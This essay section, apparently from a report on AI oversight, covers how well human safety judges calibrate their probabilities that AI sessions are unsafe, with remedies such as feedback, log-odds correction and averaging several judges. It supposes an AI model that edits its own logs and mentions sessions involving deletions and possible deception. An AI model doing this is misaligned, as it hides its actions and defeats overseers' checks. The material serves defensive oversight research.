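An AI system's output is hard to judge partly because it is fluent whether or not it is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read language models' answers with explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. People's estimates were little better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78.

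Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's own confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure"), people's confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the researchers simulated this matching by selecting from answers they had already collected. The models are also now old, and most participants knew little about the subjects. An expert with a log to check should do better, but a safety judge could still easily mistake a long, detailed summary for strong evidence.

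People also misjudge the work they do with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024; journal version February 2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 law school admission problems with AI help. The participants scored about three points higher than people without AI but overestimated their own scores by about four, according to a commentary by Renstrom (2026) for the radio station WBUR. An AI assistant could therefore make a safety judge more accurate but less well calibrated, and a test that measured only accuracy would not detect the worse calibration.

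How people use AI seems to affect how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. In the first study of *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), confidence tracked accuracy less closely among participants who asked for AI advice. In the second study, merely seeing advice had no such effect. People who ask for advice may differ from those who don't, so asking may not have caused the difference.

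Poorly calibrated confidence can still help predict which judgments are correct. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people remembered which ideas were their own and which came from an AI system, and found that confidence was a "reliable but modest predictor" of accuracy overall. When people had used AI for only part of the work, however, their confidence predicted almost nothing about whether they correctly remembered who had the idea. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated some hasty generalisations as fairly logical but were less confident in those ratings. If safety judges are also less confident when they mistakenly judge something safe, the cases they clear with low confidence are good candidates for a second review.

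### Training and second thoughts

The most direct way to improve judges' calibration is to score their probabilities and show them the results. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment in which 14 people judged how pairs of words were related and saw their calibration after each session. By the fifth day, their calibration errors had fallen by 48% on average, while those of six people without this feedback had risen by 36%.

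The improvement may not carry over to other work. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. Three training sessions had much the same effect as a longer course. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks, so a developer should test judges before paying to train them.

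Learning more about the task may improve a judge's calibration as much as practice with probabilities does, and may also make the judge more accurate. In a 1962 study by Stuart Oskamp, students used personality test results to decide whether hospital patients had psychiatric or medical problems. One group learned rules for reading the results. Its accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while its confidence stayed at 78%, and its calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.10. The other group got feedback on its calibration. Its confidence fell from 78% to 74% while its accuracy stayed at 68%, and its calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.11.

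A simpler remedy is to have judges write down a reason they might be wrong before they state a probability. Koriat and colleagues found that this improved calibration, whereas writing down a supporting reason did not. *Known Unknowns* (Fox, Sloman and co-authors, 2015) argues that overconfidence often comes from neglecting missing evidence. It found that asking people to consider what they didn't know reduced overconfidence more than asking them to consider the alternative answer.

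That seems particularly useful for judges who read summaries. Suppose 38% of the sessions in a test are unsafe. When the judge from the running example reads full transcripts, about 6% of the sessions the judge clears are unsafe. If the judge instead reads summaries that omit the decisive event in 30% of unsafe sessions, 19% of the cleared sessions are unsafe. The summaries of those extra sessions look harmless, so the judge has to allow for what a summary may have omitted. Asking "What could this summary have left out?" might help, but the developer would need to check that the question doesn't just make judges raise every number they give.

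### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The developer can also leave the judge alone and correct the probabilities with a formula. One method that Lichtenstein and colleagues discuss fits a straight line to the logarithms of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c}=A+B\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

$r$ is the stated probability and $c$ is the corrected one. In the example, $A$ is about $-0.38$ and $B$ is about 0.46, which turns "90%" into 65% and "10%" into 20%. These values would also turn "70%" into 50%, but the judge never said "70%" in the test, so that figure depends entirely on assuming a straight line. The base-rate correction changes only $A$, which becomes about $-4.5$ when 1% of sessions are unsafe.

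On the 100 test sessions, the correction removes all the reliability error and lowers the Brier score from 0.218 to 0.187. These results overstate the improvement because the formula was fitted to the same sessions. The developer needs to test the correction on new sessions, and again whenever the AI system or the summariser changes. Resolution stays at 0.049 because the correction leaves the same sessions in the same groups. If judges learn how the correction works, they may start exaggerating to cancel it out, so the developer should keep collecting scores.

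Despite these limits, statistical correction is probably the best thing to try first with a judge who is consistently overconfident. It takes almost no extra work once the test exists, and it doesn't require anyone to change their habits.

### Averaging several judges

When judges disagree, averaging their probabilities gives a lower squared error than the judges have on average. Suppose one judge gives a 90% probability that a session is unsafe and another gives 50%. If it is unsafe, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while the averaged probability of 70% has an error of 0.09. If it is safe, the judges' average error is 0.53 and the error of the averaged probability is 0.49. The gain is 0.04 either way, and it follows from the arithmetic of squared errors, whatever the judges' skill. But the best judge may still do better than the averaged probability, and averaging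 doesn't help if all the judges make the same mistake.

An average can also be too cautious. Suppose two judges in the 38% test find separate pieces of evidence, each enough on its own to justify 65%. The average is 65%, but each piece multiplies the odds by 3.03, so together they justify about 85%. If both judges noticed the same deletion, 65% is right, because the second judge has added no evidence. Developers should therefore ask judges what evidence they relied on before combining their numbers.

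### Misbehaviour missing from the test

A calibration result applies only to the mix of cases it was measured on, and a good overall result can hide errors on particular kinds of case. Suppose a judge gives each of 40 sessions a 65% chance of being unsafe, and 26 of them are unsafe. The judge is perfectly calibrated on the 40 sessions as a whole. But if 19 of the 20 sessions involving deletions are unsafe, and only seven of the 20 involving possible deception are, the judge should have said 95% for the deletion sessions and 35% for the possible deception sessions.

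The developer can find this error by plotting the two kinds separately if the test contains enough of both, but it can't do this for a kind of misbehaviour that the test doesn't contain. If a new model starts editing its own logs and no test session includes this, nobody knows how accurate a judge's "10%" is for such sessions. Neither training nor the correction formula can supply that information, and averaging the estimates of judges who have never seen the problem may only make a shared mistake look more precise.

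Even a sensible judge may look badly calibrated when cases are related. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that people who don't learn the outcomes as they go can expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the cases as independent. Suppose 20 sessions contain the same strange log edit, and the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the edit is malicious, which would make all 20 sessions unsafe. Otherwise, all 20 are safe. The judge should give each session a 30% chance of being unsafe, but the observed share of unsafe sessions will be either 100% or 0%.

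A developer can roughly estimate how well calibration carries over to new kinds of misbehaviour by leaving out one known kind at a time. If the test covers six kinds, the developer fits the correction formula on five, checks the result on the sixth, and repeats this until each has been left out once. If a corrected "20%" corresponds to an actual rate of anywhere from 5% to 60%, depending on which kind was left out, the developer shouldn't rely on a 20% estimate for a session that looks unlike anything in the test. The range could be even wider for a kind that nobody has recognised yet, because all six kinds in the test are already known.
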